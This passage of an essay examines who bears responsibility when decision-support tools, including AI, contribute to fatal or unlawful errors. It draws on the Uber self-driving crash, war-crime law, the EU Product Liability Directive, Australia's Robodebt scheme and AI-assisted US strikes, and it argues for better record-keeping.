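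The reply works best when deploying the machine was reckless. Suppose instead that doctors make a fatal error in 3 of every 1,000 scans and a new tool does so in only 1. A hospital that adopts the tool prevents two of every three such deaths, and it seems unfair to blame the hospital for the third. But even though nobody may be to blame, the hospital can still have to answer for that death and owe the patient's family compensation and an honest explanation.

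Decision support can leave a gap in responsibility even though a person makes the final choice. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, warns that users of complex tools may be willing to engage with an output but "simply unable" to do so meaningfully. If a commander couldn't have found the error, responsibility shifts to whoever gave the commander the tool and the deadline.

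### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest the accident. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

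In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

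Vasquez was partly at fault, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also faulted Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, though the failure had several causes. Elish's idea explains how an operator can end up with the blame in such cases, but it doesn't show that the operator is innocent.

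People sometimes blame the machine first, as Albergotti notes they did after the Minab strike. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI doesn't change who is responsible for a mistake but makes people feel less responsible, which could make them more willing to use force.

Fear of blame can also make operators follow a tool they doubt. Arab News quotes Stanislav Petrov as saying that nobody would have objected if he had passed on the false missile warning. Operators who follow a wrong output can put part of the blame on the software, but they may bear all of it if they override a correct one. An organisation that wants operators to check outputs honestly therefore has to protect those who reject an output for good reasons, even when the output turns out to be correct.

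### When lack of training is an excuse

Civil courts rarely lower the standard of care for beginners. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, because the person she injured was hurt just as badly. English courts also expect a junior doctor to meet the standard of the post, though the doctor can meet it by asking a senior colleague for help. These rules make sense for deciding who pays, but they are little help in judging whether the beginner deserves blame.

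American military law comes closer to the moral question because service members can be punished for dereliction if they neglect a duty, but not if they fail through ineptitude. The Manual for Courts-Martial gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify.

An analyst who misread a chatbot may deserve the same excuse, depending on what they knew about their own limits and whether they could have refused the task or asked for help. Suppose an analyst who has never used a chatbot gets an hour to identify a cargo with one, and asks for an experienced colleague but doesn't get one. Most of the blame then belongs to the supervisor. The analyst would no longer deserve the excuse if they had read and ignored a warning that chatbots invent findings.

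The armoured-vehicle specialist who has to report on chemicals is a harder case, because she has passed the course and may not realise that it left out what she needs. If her certificate doesn't name the subjects it covers, the people who issued it share the blame for her overconfidence.

An analyst who skipped the Pentagon's optional training for GenAI.mil has a weaker excuse than one who was offered none. But a department that urges everyone to use a service without requiring training can foresee that many will use it untrained, so it can't fairly blame them alone.

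Relying on someone else to check is also only a partial excuse. Lavingia replied that others would vet his contract list, but this excuses him only as far as he had good reason to think they had the time and knowledge to do it.

### Honest mistakes in war

The ICRC holds that people and their commanders are responsible for legal judgments in war, whatever tools they use, but concedes that AI tools may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

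Criminal responsibility is hard to enforce even without AI, because most war crimes require proof of what the accused had in mind. Killing a civilian on purpose is a war crime, and *Mistakes in War* (2024) asks whether killing one by mistake ever is. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake" and disciplined nobody. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded they hadn't known the building was a hospital.

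A prosecutor would have a better chance of conviction if it were enough to prove recklessness, meaning that the accused saw a serious risk of hitting civilians and went ahead anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court.

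Long target lists make the idea of knowledge harder to apply. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 strikes and knows that 0.5% of the records are wrong. The chance that at least one strike will hit the wrong building is over 99% (1 − 0.995^1000), so the commander is almost certain to attack civilians by mistake. But prosecutors normally charge particular attacks, and the chance of a mistake for any particular building is only 1 in 200, which is far from knowledge.

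Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule covers careless commanders, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the reviewers of the Minab target honestly believed that the school was a military building, there may be no crime for their commander to answer for. The software doesn't count as a subordinate either, because it can't commit a crime.

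An article in Lawfare blames the Minab strike on the Defense Department's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Criminal law is poorly suited to such failures because each person involved may have acted in good faith. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even if no one is found guilty. A similar rule for decision-support tools would compensate more families, but only if they could show that a tool had played a part.

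### Negligence and faulty products

Outside war, a victim usually has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and harmed them as a result. This is fairly straightforward if a doctor follows a chatbot's advice that any competent doctor would have rejected, but nearly impossible for most victims of a budget cut. If a cancelled contract adds 50 deaths to the 15,000 expected among elderly patients, as in the earlier example, the chance that it caused any particular death is about 0.3% (50 ÷ 15,050). Courts normally require more than 50%, so all 50 families would lose their cases against the agency.

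Another obstacle is that American officials sued for violating constitutional rights are usually immune from damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Because AI decision support is new, a victim may find no earlier case that is similar enough.

Victims in the European Union should soon find it easier to sue developers. The revised Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

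Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. If a software defect contributed to a patient's death, a mistake by the doctor doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family.

The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it is less clear when a wrong answer counts as a defect. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court decided that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company might argue that its answers are like that column. A victim could reply that the program that produces the answers is the product, and that a misleading confidence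 score is a flaw in how the company presents it. Nobody will know which argument wins until courts have heard some cases.

The directive mainly covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate someone who wrongly lost a benefit. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove carelessness in cases involving AI.

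### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows who answers when a government relies on a bad calculation. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used the calculation to claim back welfare payments. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that it compared fortnightly benefit records with tax office records of annual income, and often assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

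Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a $500 benefit in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 in each one, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each fortnight she received it. She then gets a demand for $5,850, though she owes nothing.

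Officials had occasionally averaged incomes before, but usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful*. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with years-old payslips. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. Felicity de Somerville told a reporter that the government took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, which left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter.

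A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to BBC's *Robodebt*. The Commission found that at least three people had killed themselves as a result of the scheme and was confident there had been others. The agency could not give figures, and Holmes accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could collect them reliably, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

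Alan Tudge, a minister at the time, knew of two deaths possibly related to the robodebt scheme but didn't review it. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that Tudge's department and another may have reviewed the individual cases, but the deaths didn't lead either department to review the whole scheme. A reviewer who looks at one person's file can easily treat a mistake as isolated, even when the same formula has produced thousands of others.

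Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The article sums up the inquiry's message as a call for a human in the loop. That would not have been enough, because an official who follows an unlawful formula by hand also produces unlawful debts, though more slowly. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of a later disciplinary inquiry, lists a manual programme as the scheme's first stage.

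The state paid the most. In 2020 it settled a class action for a sum usually given as A$1.2 billion, much of it in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Individuals faced much less. Ransley's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports that the disciplinary inquiry examined 16 public servants and found that 12 had broken their code of conduct, 97 times in all. Two of the 12 were former department heads. Four still worked for the government and received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, according to SBS, but no framework existed for punishing those who had left. Parliament had to amend the law in 2024 to make clear that the inquiry could cover former department heads.

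The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. Sorensen recounts in *Mistake or misconduct?* that an inspector then found the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A new investigation ended in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials. In 2015, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and in 2017, Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government.

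Neither will face prosecution as a result. The commission thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors can't use key admissions it obtained. Investigators with the power to demand answers may therefore learn what happened without being able to get anyone convicted.

The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. A commander who approved the ship's boarding could make the same defence. That defence may be fair in a particular case, but it also gives leaders a reason not to ask where advice came from.

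### What an inquiry needs to see

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It had found so little direct evidence of what officials had done that it relied heavily on emails and briefing notes. With an AI tool, an inquiry would need more:

| Question | Record that could answer it |
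|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI, and for which step? | A required entry in the file on each strike, report or payment |
| What did the operator ask? | The whole conversation, plus any standing instructions to the tool |
| What evidence did the tool use? | Copies of the documents it retrieved, with dates |
| What produced the answer? | The model's exact version and settings |
| What did the decision-maker see? | The screen at the time of approval, and how long each document was open |
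| Was the operator qualified? | Training records, and the name of whoever assigned the task |
| Did anyone object? | Drafts, rejected outputs and written disagreements |

An inquiry can't replace these records by asking the tool the same question again, because a chatbot may answer differently the second time and the developer may have retired the model. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told Congress in September 2026 that people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The original output would at least show what the operator had to work with.

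Storage space isn't much of an excuse for not keeping text records. Twenty million exchanges of 10 kilobytes each total 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Video and satellite images need far more space, and secret records need protection.

Records also have to be kept long enough for a later inquiry to use them. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but the Royal Commission into Robodebt began seven years after the scheme started.

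Software logs won't capture everything. The Royal Commission wanted departments to finish any draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't, so that officials couldn't leave unwelcome advice in draft. Better records may make people more reluctant to write down their doubts, so inquiries will still have to interview them.

### The Iraq strikes of February 2024

The US military appears not to have recorded whether anyone used AI, which is the simplest record in the table. On 2 February 2024, it carried out more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

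One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI use in the targeting, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

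Both statements could be true, although Airwars sees an apparent contradiction between them. If the files don't record the use of AI, investigators will find no indication of it even if someone used it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they haven't examined the technology used to choose targets.

The missing record matters because Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, according to Airwars. The AI's developers would need to know if it picked out the car, but wrongly blaming it would distract from whatever did go wrong. If the military can't determine whether AI picked the target of a single strike, nobody can count how often AI contributes to such deaths.

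A partial solution already exists. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The military could require the same information in the file on each strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties also cover AI's involvement. This would work only if units recorded AI's involvement at the time.

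### The inspector general's review

Someone also has to collect and study such records. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent and respond to civilian harm, whether or not AI is involved. The actions included creating a shared database of incidents and common terms for how certain an assessment is. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the September 2025 deadline.

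Some of the delay came from slow hiring and weak leadership. The committee in charge didn't settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, the plan's final year, and it relied on offices to report their own progress.

In February 2025, two senior officials separately proposed major changes, including shrinking or closing the civilian protection centre that federal law requires the Pentagon to run. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. The committee didn't meet, many staff left, and the Army ended funding for the database, which had been on track for first use in October 2025. The Army also stopped paying for instructors who trained "red teams", which check independently of the planners for errors such as a misidentified target. These cuts removed a way to learn from mistakes and an independent check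 that might have prevented some.

The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure it obeyed the law. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties, but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

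On the day the review came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The article notes that the military could have used the abandoned database for this. It also quotes a former head of harm assessments at the centre, who called the review a "whitewash" for understating how much the Pentagon had dismantled.
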